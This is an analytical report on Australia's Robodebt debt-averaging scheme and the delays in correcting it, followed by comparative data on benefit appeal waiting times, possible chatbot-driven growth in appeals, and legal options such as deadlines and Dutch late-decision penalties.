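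Cooperating could make things worse for recipients. According to the Tasmanian Times reprint, some people logged on and correctly confirmed their employer's name and their total pay. Nobody warned them that the program would then spread the total over the employer's dates, which often covered the whole year, even if they had worked for only part of it. In other cases, including Ines's, the system failed to match two versions of an employer's name and counted the same wages twice. The debt notices didn't explain the calculation, so recipients had trouble working out what had gone wrong.

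The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate and 114 in which it accepted averaging. The department therefore lost on averaging in 79 percent of these 545 cases. But there was only about one such case for every 1,460 debts. The count leaves out people who stopped at internal review and appeals that turned on other issues, but even if ten times as many people had appealed, fewer than one debt in a hundred would have reached the tribunal.

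### What the department did with the rulings

The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, then Australia's main merits-review body, heard benefit cases at two levels. At the first level, hearings were private and the tribunal didn't publish its decisions. The government could appeal a ruling to the second level, where the case would become public.

On 8 March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who had been a part-time member of the tribunal for almost 40 years, ruled that averaged tax data was not enough evidence to prove an overpayment or create a legal debt. He ordered Human Services to recalculate the debt using fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain itself. He also found that recipients were not responsible for supplying payslips to avoid a debt, as reported in The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023). He ruled against averaging four more times that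 year.

A Human Services lawyer reviewed the March ruling and found no legal error and no grounds for an appeal. If the ruling was right, thousands of other debts had no basis either. The department nevertheless applied each ruling of this kind only to that person's debt, taking whatever steps the tribunal ordered, and otherwise continued as before.

Existing rules should have prevented Robodebt from continuing while people were winning appeals. The law required the head of Social Services to apply policy with due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and an agreement between the departments required Human Services to refer rulings that raised significant legal or policy questions. The Commission concluded that the averaging cases raised such questions. But the departments had no system for reviewing tribunal decisions as a group, and the official who ran internal reviews at Human Services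 admitted that she had never read the March 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

Other staff had noticed that people were winning appeals. The Robodebt Royal Commission (2023) exhibit list includes a staff email whose subject line mentions a third successful appeal against the online system, then "now there's a fourth!" Another official warned that failing to appeal a ruling that wiped out a debt would "open up Pandora's box".

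The lack of publication also affected later appeals, because Human Services didn't tell tribunal members about the earlier rulings or its decision not to appeal them. Members who had never heard of these rulings sometimes accepted averaging, and the Commission found that the 114 decisions in the department's favour did not consider the relevant law. Human Services had helped to prolong disagreement among members by not telling them about the rulings, and it then cited that disagreement to argue that it could reject Carney's reasoning.

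In 2018 Social Services began an appeal against another ruling that averaging was unlawful, then dropped it. A government lawyer had noted that an appeal would make the question of legality public and undermine the approach behind the online system. Officials also justified not appealing by saying that further litigation would be hard on recipients. The Commission doubted this was the real motive and said in any case it could not outweigh concerns about the legality of an entire program.

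### Legal advice that went nowhere

Officials requested legal advice on averaging three times in 2017 and 2018. The acting head of Human Services made the first request in January 2017. The Commission found that the department's permanent head had staff stop work on the advice because she was concerned that the Ombudsman, who was about to investigate, might learn the scheme was unlawful.

Social Services obtained its own advice that month from one of the lawyers who had worked on the 2014 warning. The advice supported averaging as a "last resort" when a recipient had not provided other information, but cited no legislation or case for this. The Commission considered the advice wrong and found that a colleague had pressured the lawyer.

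The third request came after Carney, who was no longer on the tribunal, published a critical article in 2018. Social Services hired a private law firm, Clayton Utz, which advised in a draft dated 14 August 2018 that averaging was not permissible. The department paid the bill but never asked for a final version, and the official responsible didn't brief the minister or the head of the department. In 2017, Human Services had also stopped the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers from finalising a critical report.

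Even after people with Robodebts died, officials didn't reconsider the method that had produced the debts, though they sometimes examined individual cases. The Commission heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide, and it knew of other deaths.

### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

Unlike the tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate the whole scheme without waiting for an individual appeal. It did so in early 2017 and asked for the departments' legal advice. According to the Attorney-General's Department's summary of the Commission's report, Social Services first sent only the new, favourable advice. When pressed, it also provided the 2014 warning, but falsely said that Human Services had changed the proposal to resolve the lawyers' concerns. The head of Social Services then assured the Ombudsman in a letter that the system met legislative requirements.

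The Ombudsman's April 2017 report criticised the technology and the department's communication with recipients. But it accepted that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information and that its business rules reflected the law. Ministers and officials cited the report for years as evidence that Robodebt was legal.

Deception only partly explains why the scheme continued. The Ombudsman's office could compel answers and documents, and the Commission thought it should have considered doing so when the departments' replies were plainly incomplete. The office also didn't obtain its own legal advice. Human Services officials came to treat the contents of the Ombudsman's report as negotiable.

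Much the same happened two years later. In February 2019 the Ombudsman sent Human Services a draft follow-up report with a section on the scheme's legality. The department's new head objected, writing that the legal position was "not uncertain", and the Ombudsman removed the section on 13 March. Two weeks later, lawyers from the Australian Government Solicitor's office advised the department that it had no adequate legal basis for using averaging in a case already before the Federal Court. The department did not tell the Ombudsman, who was about to publish the report.

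### Two cases in the Federal Court

The applicant, Madeleine Masterton, had asked the court on 4 February 2019 to review her debt. Human Services recalculated it five days later. After the government's lawyers advised in March that she was likely to win, the department used other income evidence to reduce her debt to nothing, hoping to end the case. It could have conceded, or defended averaging in court and obtained a ruling. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that a former manager told the Commission the department still considered averaging valid. Holmes asked why the department had not wanted a ruling if it was so confident.

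The case prompted Human Services to consult the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, but the department took five months to prepare the request. On 24 September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The department's minister did not learn of this advice until 29 October.

Deanna Amato had meanwhile brought a second case on 6 June. In October a barrister told the department that it had no properly arguable defence. The government conceded, and in late November the court declared, with both sides' consent, that a decision-maker could not conclude from averaged tax data that Amato had a debt. Victoria Legal Aid, which represented her, said the same reasoning applied to every debt based solely on averaging.

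### How long correction took

Amato's redress latency is hard to measure exactly. Centrelink claimed that she owed $2,754 related to study benefits from 2011–12. The Canberra Times' *'Irrational': Government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the agency sent eight letters to an old address, and that she learned of the debt only when it took her entire tax refund of $1,709.87. The newspaper dates this to 2018, while Carney (2019), in *Robodebt failed its day in court, what now?*, gives January 2019. Counting from January 2019, about ten months passed before the court order, less than six of them after she filed her case. This count leaves out the time before she knew about the debt, and she did not necessarily get her money back on the date of the order.

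People who didn't appeal generally waited longer. Someone who received a false debt in September 2016 waited three years and eight months, until May 2020, before the government even announced refunds.

A reasonable starting point for measuring systemic latency is 1 July 2015, when large-scale averaging began. The table shows how many days had passed since then at each stage.

| Date | Event | Days since 1 July 2015 |
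|---|---|---:|
| 8 March 2017 | Carney rules that averaging cannot prove a debt | 616 |
| 14 August 2018 | Clayton Utz advises that averaging is not permissible | 1,140 |
| 4 February 2019 | Masterton applies to the Federal Court | 1,314 |
| 27 March 2019 | Government lawyers advise that Masterton is likely to win | 1,365 |
| 24 September 2019 | The Solicitor-General gives an opinion | 1,546 |
| 19 November 2019 | The government announces an end to debts based solely on averaging | 1,602 |

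Systemic latency was 1,602 days, or about four years and five months. It would be up to two months longer if counted from the pilot, and 1,826 days if counted from July 2015 until the scheme closed completely. Of the 1,602 days, 986 (62 percent) came after Carney's first ruling, in which a body with authority over individual debts clearly stated the defect. The Commission's count of adverse cases goes back to 2016, so 62 percent is a conservative figure.

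Most of the people affected probably received their debts after the problem was public. The 99,404 people with averaged debts in January 2017 were about a fifth of Carney's eventual total of 526,000. The comparison is rough because the January figure covers the online system but not the earlier manual version.

### Would faster appeals have stopped it?

If the tribunal had decided every appeal on the day it arrived, the people who appealed would have had their debts corrected sooner, but Human Services would still have been free to ignore the tribunal's reasoning in everyone else's case. In 2023–24, the median tribunal case involving Services Australia, the department's successor, took 16 weeks, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). If appeals took that long during Robodebt, halving the time would have saved a typical appellant eight weeks in a scheme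 that ran for more than four years.

Faster appeals would not have made the debts lawful. Government lawyers had identified the legal problem before the scheme began, and the harm would have been easiest to prevent in early 2015, when the proposal went to Cabinet.

The Commission concluded that individual review "could make no impression" on a failure of this size. In a 2021 judgment on a class action by recipients, the Federal Court said the hardship could have been avoided if the government had either heeded the tribunal's decisions or appealed to a court to settle the question. These views are compatible because the tribunal had correctly identified the defect by March 2017, but its ruling affected the wider scheme only if the department chose to act on it.

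Carney thinks the department's failure to act was strategic. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling robodebt* (2023), he says that the government "gamed" the tribunal by never appealing any of 220 adverse rulings to its second level, where they would have become public. His count is lower than the Commission's 431, and he doesn't mention the 2018 appeal that Social Services began and then abandoned. In his 2026 lecture, Carney makes the same charge about the early Federal Court cases and the Ombudsman's investigation. He says the government gave way in any case that might set a precedent and kept the policy for everyone else. He argues that Australian law has become good at resolving individual benefit disputes but still deals poorly with harm to large groups.

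Carney is not a neutral observer, because his own rulings are at the centre of this dispute. The abandoned appeal and the handling of Masterton's case support his account, because in both the government avoided a public ruling that it had reason to think might go against it. Neglect better explains other parts of the record, because officials couldn't exploit rulings they hadn't read, and the departments had no procedure for drawing general lessons from individual cases.

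Better tracking of appeal rulings would help a department that had overlooked them, but not one that wanted to hide them. Publishing the rulings is more useful against concealment, because the next recipient's lawyer can cite them. The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended both.

Publishing a decision may still not be enough to change a department's practice. In August 2024 a published tribunal decision cast doubt on how Social Services was recalculating debts in a separate dispute over income apportionment, the division of earnings between benefit periods. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, the department announced that October that it would continue its reviews under its own reading of the law. But it did so openly, so affected people could know there was something to challenge.

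Agencies could be required to take one of the Federal Court's two options, heeding a ruling or appealing it, within a set time. If Human Services had had 90 days after Carney's first ruling to stop averaging or appeal, it would have been in breach after 6 June 2017, 896 days before the government gave up the practice. But the ruling was unpublished, so hardly anyone outside the government would have known that the 90 days had begun.

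## How long do appeals take now, and is AI lengthening the queue?

Appeals against Centrelink debts are faster than they were a few years ago. In October 2024, the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the tribunal that operated during the Robodebt years. Its *ART Caseload Report* (2026) gives a median of 10 weeks for the Centrelink cases the tribunal finished in July 2026. In 2023–24, the median for cases involving Services Australia was 16 weeks. Appeals in Britain and parts of the United States take much longer, and some backlogs there are growing quickly.

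The official statistics don't separate appeals against automated decisions from appeals against decisions by officials, but they are still informative because a person with a computer-generated debt usually joins the same queue as everyone else.

### Australia and the United Kingdom

Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal has kept its Centrelink queue short while its other queues have lengthened. In its first months, the tribunal had 90,175 cases on hand and a median time of 41 weeks (Administrative Review Tribunal, 2024). By July 2026 it had 133,745 cases and a median of 63 weeks. Migration and refugee cases made up 88 percent of that caseload, while only 1,840 cases concerned Centrelink. The tribunal has made first reviews of Centrelink decisions one of its priorities for 2026–27, because many applicants live on the payments in dispute (Administrative Review Tribunal, 2026).

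The law sets no general deadline for these reviews, although it sets one for some other types of case. The Administrative Review Tribunal aims to finish 90 percent of social security cases within six months. The July report gives the share finished within 12 months (98 percent), so it doesn't directly show whether the tribunal is meeting that target. The tribunal changed the original decision in 24 percent of Centrelink cases, including those where Centrelink agreed to the change.

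In the United Kingdom, the social security tribunal received 46,000 appeals between April and June 2026, 55 percent more than in the same months of 2025, but closed only 31,000. At the end of June it had 129,000 open cases, up 63 percent in a year. The cases it closed had taken 37 weeks on average, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). No law sets a deadline for the tribunal to decide a benefit appeal.

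People who appeal now will probably wait longer than 37 weeks. At 31,000 cases a quarter, the tribunal would need about 54 weeks to clear the 129,000 cases already open. The government's statisticians suspect they have over-counted open cases by about 5,000, but correcting for that would only reduce the estimate to 52 weeks.

Many of the people waiting go on to win. The tribunal ruled for the claimant in 60 percent of the cases it cleared at a hearing. The rate was 67 percent for personal independence payment (PIP), a disability benefit that accounts for most of the appeals, and 45 percent for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. These percentages exclude the third of cases that ended without a hearing. Wins at a hearing made up about 39 percent of all closed cases, which is the fairer figure to compare with Australia's 24 percent. Neither figure is an error rate for the agency,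 because people who appeal are not a random sample and some win by bringing new evidence.

### The United States

US states run unemployment insurance, but the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard for Appeals Promptness* (1972) requires them to decide appeals with "the greatest promptness that is administratively feasible". A state complies if it issues at least 60 percent of first-level decisions within 30 days of the appeal and at least 80 percent within 45 days. Those percentages were still in force in July 2026. The US Secretary of Labor can stop a state's administrative funding if the state fails to comply substantially.

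Many states have missed the standard. Nationally, states issued only 23.3 percent of first-level decisions within 30 days in fiscal year 2023, when they were still recovering from the pandemic, according to the US Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025). More recent state figures vary widely. The Washington Employment Security Department (2026) reported to the federal government that it issued 27 percent of its decisions within 30 days and 84 percent within 45 in April 2026, which was far below the first threshold but met the second. Michigan, which had used the faulty fraud-detection system a decade earlier, resolved most first-level disputes in about 24 days in 2025, according to Moody on the Market's *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*.

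In Massachusetts, nearly 13,000 people were waiting for an appeal decision in March 2026, compared with 1,600 a year earlier. News From The States reports that the state takes an average of 68.6 days to issue a decision, against a federal benchmark of 30. That figure is more likely the average age of appeals still pending, which is what the 30-day benchmark in the US Department of Labor's *Core Measures* applies to. If so, the full wait will be longer. The backlog reportedly grew because the state caught up on initial decisions and expanded its fraud checks, both of which leave more people with something to appeal.

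In March 2026, claimants in Oregon won 444 of 1,469 first-level decisions on their appeals, a reversal rate of 30 percent, according to the State of Oregon's *5130* (2026), a monthly report to the federal government.

The federal government focuses less on the speed of appeals than the regulation might suggest. The unemployment insurance performance table in the US Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* covers the speed of first payments, the improper payment rate and the share of overpayments that states detect, but not appeals. A state that raised more overpayment debts and took longer to hear appeals against them could look better in that table.

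Social Security disability appeals take longer and have no statutory deadline. An applicant first asks for reconsideration and then, if that fails, for a hearing before an administrative law judge. In fiscal year 2025, reconsideration took 241 days on average and the hearing stage took 284, according to the Social Security Administration's *FY 2025 Actual Performance*. An applicant who waited the average time at both stages would wait 525 days, not counting any gap between them.

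Hearings have since become faster, but the queue for them has grown. Average processing time fell from 285 days to 266 in the fiscal year to April 2026, compared with a year earlier, according to the Social Security Administration. Over roughly the same period, the number of pending hearings rose from 281,000 to 357,771, according to Advocator's *Social Security Hearing Updates 2026*. That already exceeded the agency's projection of 349,000 for the end of the fiscal year, reported by Allsup (2026). Both firms make money representing claimants and have a commercial interest in making them worry, but they cite the agency's own data. People now joining the queue may wait longer than 266 days.

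Chronicle Legal, a site that compiles the agency's data, calculates that judges approved 57.6 percent of the claims they decided in the year to July 2026. Most of these cases concern refused benefits rather than false debts, so they indicate the review system's capacity, not the accuracy of automated enforcement.

### What the official clocks leave out

As in Ines's case, the official times cover only the middle of a person's redress latency. All four end at or before the decision. The table shows where each one starts and what may come before it.

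| System | Clock starts | Earlier review left out | Limit or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK social security tribunal | When the person lodges the appeal | Mandatory Reconsideration | No legal limit |
| Australian tribunal, Centrelink cases | When the person applies to the tribunal | Centrelink's internal review | Own target: 90% within 6 months |
| US unemployment appeals, first level | When the person files the appeal | Usually none | Federal standard: 60% within 30 days, 80% within 45 |
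| US Social Security disability hearings | When the person requests a hearing | Reconsideration | No legal limit |

In some systems, most people leave during the omitted stage. Since 2013, most British claimants have had to ask the Department for Work and Pensions for an internal review, called a Mandatory Reconsideration, before they can appeal. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* reports that the department left its decision unchanged in 74 percent of completed PIP reconsiderations in 2025–26, and that only 44 percent of those claimants went on to appeal. If everyone who asked for reconsideration had gone directly to the tribunal, it would have received at least three times as many appeals. That is an upper-bound scenario, but it shows that the 37-week figure covers a minority of the people who dispute a decision.

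### Are chatbots adding to demand?

Writing an appeal used to take time and some confidence with official language. A chatbot can now draft one in minutes. This has very likely affected the number of appeals, but the size of the effect is much harder to establish.

The claim is now made even about the Administrative Court, which hears judicial reviews in England and Wales. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) count 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be 5,260, which is 44 percent more than in 2025, although they give the increase as 36 percent. Much of the growth is in a category that includes social security, housing and planning cases.

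Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge in charge of the court, told a meeting of court users in June that he suspected people without lawyers were using AI to help file claims. Guy and Tomlinson treat this as a theory to test. They note that judicial review caseloads have always risen and fallen for many reasons, and they would expect AI to have more effect on complaint systems that are free or cheap to enter.

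Ombudsmen run systems of that kind, and their caseloads are growing too. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) reports that the number of complaints considered by six UK ombudsman schemes rose by between 16 and 42 percent from 2022–23 to 2024–25. Three of the schemes reported that more people were using generative AI to write complaints. The briefing calls this "emerging evidence" and also lists strained public services and greater public awareness as causes. It concludes that the causes of demand remain "insufficiently understood", and the ombudsman was commissioning research into them.

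Growth has since accelerated in at least one scheme. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* (2026) reports that complaints about English councils and social care rose by 33 percent in a year, more than double the previous year's increase. The rise was consistent across every service area, which suggests a common cause. That cause could be chatbots, but it could also be a squeeze on council budgets.

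Staff who handle complaints are less doubtful that AI is adding to their work. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the Parliamentary Ombudsman's office told MPs that AI tools were driving demand and that "we can see it in our casework". Public servants complained similarly of an "AI clog" in TechRadar's *Everyone's got a free lawyer*. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. Caseworkers can often recognise a chatbot's prose, so their evidence that people use these tools is good, but they can't tell from the writing whether the person would have complained anyway.

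The Institute for Fiscal Studies has the best measurements of what caused the British tribunal backlogs, and they mostly suggest causes other than AI. Its researchers divided the growth in appeals among more applications for a service, more refusals and a greater tendency to appeal. For asylum, almost all of the growth between 2016 and 2025 came from more claims and from the Home Office deciding them faster. A greater tendency to appeal accounted for about 6 percent. For special educational needs it accounted for 44 percent, but that comparison starts in 2016–17, long before chatbots were in common use.

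PIP claimants became less likely to appeal, the opposite of what the AI theory predicts. In 2019–20, 52 percent of people whose award stayed the same after reconsideration went on to appeal, compared with 44 percent in 2025–26. The share of people who asked for reconsideration also fell. Chatbots may have persuaded some people to appeal, but other changes over those six years outweighed any such effect.

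These data end in March 2026, just before the quarter in which new appeals to the social security tribunal were 55 percent higher than a year earlier. PIP appeals rose by 52 percent, Universal Credit appeals by 48 percent and Disability Living Allowance appeals by 187 percent. AI may be starting to increase the number of appeals, or the department may have made more adverse decisions. Distinguishing the two requires a count of the decisions that people could have appealed.

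Another test is whether the extra cases are weaker. Guy and Tomlinson suggest looking at the stage where judges filter out unarguable judicial review claims, since people using chatbots without legal advice might file more of them. By the same reasoning, weaker benefit appeals should lower the share that succeed. The social security tribunal's reversal rate at hearings was 60 percent in both spring 2025 and spring 2026, which gives no sign of a large increase in hopeless cases. But the cases it closed in spring 2026 were 37 weeks old on average, so most began before the surge. The reversal rates for 2027 will be more informative.

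Ombudsmen still upheld a high share of complaints in 2024–25, with 75 percent upheld at the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman and 83 percent at the council and social care scheme. Those rates mainly cover complaints that passed an initial screening, so they could stay high even if staff were screening out many more weak complaints.

Outside appeals, researchers have found that AI substantially increases how much people write. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a study of more than two million scientific preprints in which authors who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on their field and background. The paper argues that when submissions grow at a compound rate, hiring reviewers only postpones the overload. If the workload grows by 30 percent a year, for example, doubling the number of reviewers delays the overload by 2.6 years.

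That argument applies less well to appeals than to preprints, because a person can appeal only after an adverse decision. If every PIP claimant whose award stayed the same after reconsideration had appealed in 2025–26, the tribunal would have received about 198,000 PIP appeals instead of 87,000, or 2.3 times as many. The total could have been higher if more people had also asked for reconsideration, but it could not have kept compounding. The agency controls the upper limit through the number of adverse decisions it makes.

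### More appeals can mean better access

Guy and Tomlinson point out that a rising caseload can be a sign of better access to justice. The PIP figures suggest there is room to improve that access. Of every 100 people who completed a reconsideration in 2025–26, 74 got no change, and about 41 of those did not appeal. Claimants who did appeal succeeded 65 percent of the time. If the 41 had weaker cases and would have won only half as often, about 13 of them would have been left with a wrong decision.

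If a chatbot helps one of those 13 people to appeal, an error that would have lasted indefinitely might be corrected in about a year. Everyone behind that person in the queue waits slightly longer, and the official average wait rises. An agency that judged itself only by waiting times would count this as a failure, even though fewer errors remained uncorrected. The Institute for Fiscal Studies makes the related point that a fall in appeals is welcome if officials are making better decisions, but not if new procedural barriers are keeping out people with good cases.

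Better access still creates extra work when the documents are bad. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman warns that AI-written complaints can contain inaccuracies and raise expectations of a quick result, and TechRadar reports that complaints are becoming more numerous and longer. Caseworkers who have to check invented legal references have less time for other people's cases. If each appeal also takes longer to read, the workload grows faster than the number of appeals, but neither the tribunal statistics nor the ombudsman briefing measures reading time.

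### AI inside the review bodies

Tribunals and ombudsmen could also use AI to work faster. The Furniture & Home Improvement Ombudsman, a British scheme for consumer disputes, suggests using it to summarise case files and organise evidence. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's briefing lists "increasing the use of technology to drive productivity" among the ways schemes are coping with demand. Neither reports measured time savings or compares error rates.

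The Social Security Administration reports that it cut pending initial disability claims from nearly 1.25 million in April 2024 to 853,000 in April 2026, but these claims were awaiting a first decision, not an appeal. GovCIO Media's *SSA Cuts Wait Times, Claims Backlog Through Tech Modernization* credits technology for the improvement but gives no measure of accuracy. Some of the queue may have moved to hearings. Advocator attributes the growing hearings backlog largely to more cases arriving from earlier stages, which is the displacement that Susser describes.

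Chronicle Legal's figures imply that the average judge decided 355 cases in the year to July 2026, up 22 percent from 291 the year before, as the number of judges fell from 1,123 to 1,000. The figures can't show whether AI contributed to this increase. The approval rate fell by only about one percentage point, but that doesn't prove that judges were as accurate as before, because wrong approvals and wrong refusals could have increased together.

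Even a modest gain in productivity would help some tribunals. The Institute for Fiscal Studies estimates that the UK social security tribunal could have prevented its backlog from growing between 2021–22 and 2024–25 with about 13 percent more capacity. In 2024–25 the tribunal adjourned around one in five hearings, sometimes because evidence was missing. If software that checked files in advance had halved adjournments, the tribunal would have completed 90 of every 100 hearings instead of 80, a gain of 12.5 percent. This calculation is rough because some cases need no hearing and nobody knows how many adjournments a file check would prevent. Using software to check for missing documents is less risky than using it to draft decisions, because a person can easily verify the result.

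Drafting with AI could save more time, but it might make reviewers less careful. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that when a promotion gives patent examiners fewer hours per application, they search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones on average. That research concerns time pressure, not AI, but it suggests that a tribunal which uses AI drafts to justify higher quotas could lose accuracy even if the drafts are good. A fair test would randomly assign similar appeals to reviewers with and without the tool, then compare how long they take and how often a second reviewer finds a mistake.

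Australia is trying to save time mainly by changing procedure. A 2026 law requires the Administrative Review Tribunal to decide certain migration cases without a hearing, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026). A further bill would let the tribunal give its decision orally and provide written reasons only if a party asks for them. *Law Council of Australia notes equity issues in ART reform bill* (Neilson, 2026) reports that the Law Council, which represents the legal profession, has objected to this change and to wider powers for registrars. The Law Council is mainly concerned about migration cases, but a ruling like Carney's is also of little use to other people with the same kind of debt unless the tribunal writes down its reasons.

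## What deadline should an appeal have, and what should follow if it is missed?

If an appeal system has no legal deadline, people who have waited too long must rely on the general standards courts use to judge delay. Courts apply these standards case by case and after the fact, so an agency can rarely know in advance how much delay they will accept.

### How courts judge delay

The main American test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen et al* (1988). Mallen was the president of a small Iowa bank. After a grand jury indicted him for making false statements, a federal regulator suspended him without a hearing. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within another 60. The Court unanimously held that a 90-day wait would not always violate the constitutional right to due process. To decide how much delay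 is justified, a court should consider three factors:

- how important the person's interest is, and how much the delay harms it
- the government's reason for the delay, and how that relates to the purpose of its action
- how likely it is that the original decision was wrong

The third factor helped the regulator most, because a grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause. Usually no independent body has reviewed an automated debt. A court applying *Mallen* to Ines's case would ask whether anyone outside the agency had checked the debt before the deductions began. The agency also has a weaker reason than the regulator to act before a hearing. A dishonest banker can harm depositors while a hearing is pending, but an agency that waits for a decision can usually still collect the debt.

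Ines might still lose. A refund restores most of what she lost, and her tribunal appeal took only a little over nine months. The Court cited an earlier case in which it had declined to treat a nine-month delay as unconstitutional in itself.

The U.S. Supreme Court was stricter in *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), where New York had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after a drug test on a horse. The Court said that such a trainer was as likely as not to serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything, and that the state had little or no interest in delaying the hearing once the suspension had begun. The principle that review should come before the harm is complete is more useful for setting deadlines than a general balancing test.

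*Heckler v. Day* (1984) concerned who may set a deadline. Leon Day, a Vermont man who had lost his disability benefits, waited 167 days for reconsideration and another 173 for a hearing. A federal judge ordered the government to complete each stage within 90 days for everyone in Vermont, and to pay interim benefits to people who waited longer. The Supreme Court overturned the order by five votes to four. According to the majority opinion, reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 84-22c* (1984), Congress had known about the delays for years and had repeatedly refused to impose deadlines on disability appeals, partly because it feared they would lead to worse decisions. Courts could still order relief for individuals. Justice Marshall, dissenting, called the deadlines feasible and said they had not increased the government's costs.

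Under *Heckler*, a court reviewing a wrong automated debt would ask whether the legislature had considered deadlines and rejected them. If it had, the court could order the agency to decide Ines's appeal but could not set a limit for everyone. Congress distinguished disability claims from old-age claims because disability often requires lengthy medical evidence. The concern about quality is weaker in cases like Ines's because a debt based on data matching usually depends on pay records.

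Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing within a "reasonable time". To decide what is reasonable, the European Court of Human Rights considers how complex the case is, how the applicant and the authorities behaved, and what is at stake for the applicant. A permanent backlog does not excuse a delay. If people must object to the agency before going to court, the period starts with the objection, and it ends when the authorities carry out the judgment. Ines's period would therefore run from day 20 to at least day 447, which is much closer to her redress latency than the official statistics are. Even so, 427 days for two levels of review would probably not be a breach in an ordinary case.

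Article 6 covers disputes about benefits but generally not ordinary tax assessments, although it can cover tax penalties. Whether it applies to a dispute over a programming error could therefore depend on which agency ran the program. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has no exclusion for tax, but it binds national authorities only when they are implementing EU law. A court would first have to decide whether the debt arose under EU law, as a customs debt does but most benefit debts do not.

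Ines could not use any of these tests to work out the day her wait became unlawful. A legislature has to set a fixed deadline and decide what happens when the agency misses it.

### What should happen on day 91?

Suppose the law gives an agency 90 days to decide an appeal against a debt, and on day 91 it has not done so.

One option is for the appellant to win automatically. Under English parking law, a council that fails to answer a formal challenge within 56 days must cancel the penalty. The person doesn't have to do anything more, and the council has a strong incentive to reply on time. But the rule also cancels penalties that people owe. In the earlier example of an overloaded queue, 100 appeals a week go undecided and half of all appellants are disputing correct notices, so the agency would eventually write off about 50 genuine debts a week. People who owe money would also have a reason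 to appeal in large numbers, because a longer queue makes missed deadlines more likely. A government can tolerate this more easily for a $60 fine than for a $20,000 debt.

Another option is automatic release from enforcement. The appeal stays open, but the agency must stop taking deductions, charging interest and reporting the debt to credit bureaus. If the debt is valid, the agency can collect it later, so this rule costs the public much less than cancelling the debt in every late case. However, the agency may neglect the case, leaving the person with an unresolved debt for years. The rule also doesn't prevent deductions in the first 90 days, which is one reason to halt enforcement as soon as someone appeals.

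The law can also let the person go directly to an outside body. Under Britain's Taxes Management Act 1970, if the tax authority doesn't finish an internal review within 45 days, or another period agreed with the taxpayer, the review is treated as having upheld the authority's decision, and the taxpayer can appeal to a tribunal. This prevents an agency from holding people at internal review indefinitely, but it gives the agency the same result for doing nothing as for refusing. It also moves people into another queue, and doesn't help them if the tribunal is late.

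The mildest consequence of a missed deadline is having to publish the delay. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* combines published timelines with remedies that correct both the outcome and the underlying rule. Publication alone has a poor record. Britain publishes tribunal waiting times every quarter, and its backlog of benefit appeals has still grown. But stronger consequences depend on the same records, because someone has to know when each deadline expired.

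Recommendation 2023-7 of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, also relies on measurement and goals (*Adoption of Recommendations*, 2024). It asks agencies to record how many days each case takes to reach each important stage, across all levels of review, to set clear time goals, and to check regularly that those goals don't make decisions worse or less fair. It also recommends that agencies identify urgent and straightforward cases on arrival, resolve similar claims together and automate routine tasks such as assigning cases. The paragraph on goals provides no remedy when an agency misses one, so a person whose case runs late gains nothing directly from the goal.

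*Improving Timeliness in Agency Adjudication*, published in The Regulatory Review, reports that there has been little systematic study of what causes delays or which reforms reduce them, and concludes that no single answer suits every agency. That is a good argument against one national deadline for all appeals, but each type of appeal could still have its own deadline.

### The Dutch penalty for late decisions

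A daily payment gives the agency a financial reason to decide and the person some money while they wait. The Netherlands has had such a scheme since October 2009, according to the Staatscourant's *Wet dwangsom en beroep bij niet tijdig beslissen (algemene versie)* (2019), an official circular. It applies when an agency is late deciding an application or an objection to an earlier decision. So someone disputing an automated debt could use it if the agency was late deciding their objection.

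The person first sends the agency a notice of default. If the agency still hasn't decided two weeks later, it owes €23 a day for 14 days, then €35 a day for the next 14 and €45 a day for the last 14, up to a maximum of €1,442.

The person can also ask a court to order a decision. Courts normally add a penalty of €100 a day, up to €15,000. They can raise this to €250 a day, up to €37,500, if the agency has been unwilling to decide or the person's interest is especially important. If the agency still doesn't decide, the person can return to court any number of times.

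These payments have risen sharply. The Dutch asylum minister, van den Brink (2026), confirmed in a reply to parliamentary questions, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over door de IND uitbetaalde dwangsommen*, that the immigration service paid about €37 million in 2024 and €79 million in 2025. It paid another €99 million in the first seven months of 2026. Between the start of 2024 and May 2026, 143,190 people went to court over late decisions, and 16,570 of them won at least twice because the first court order had not been enough to get a timely decision. By late July 2026, courts had imposed total penalties of more than €100,000 in nine cases that year.

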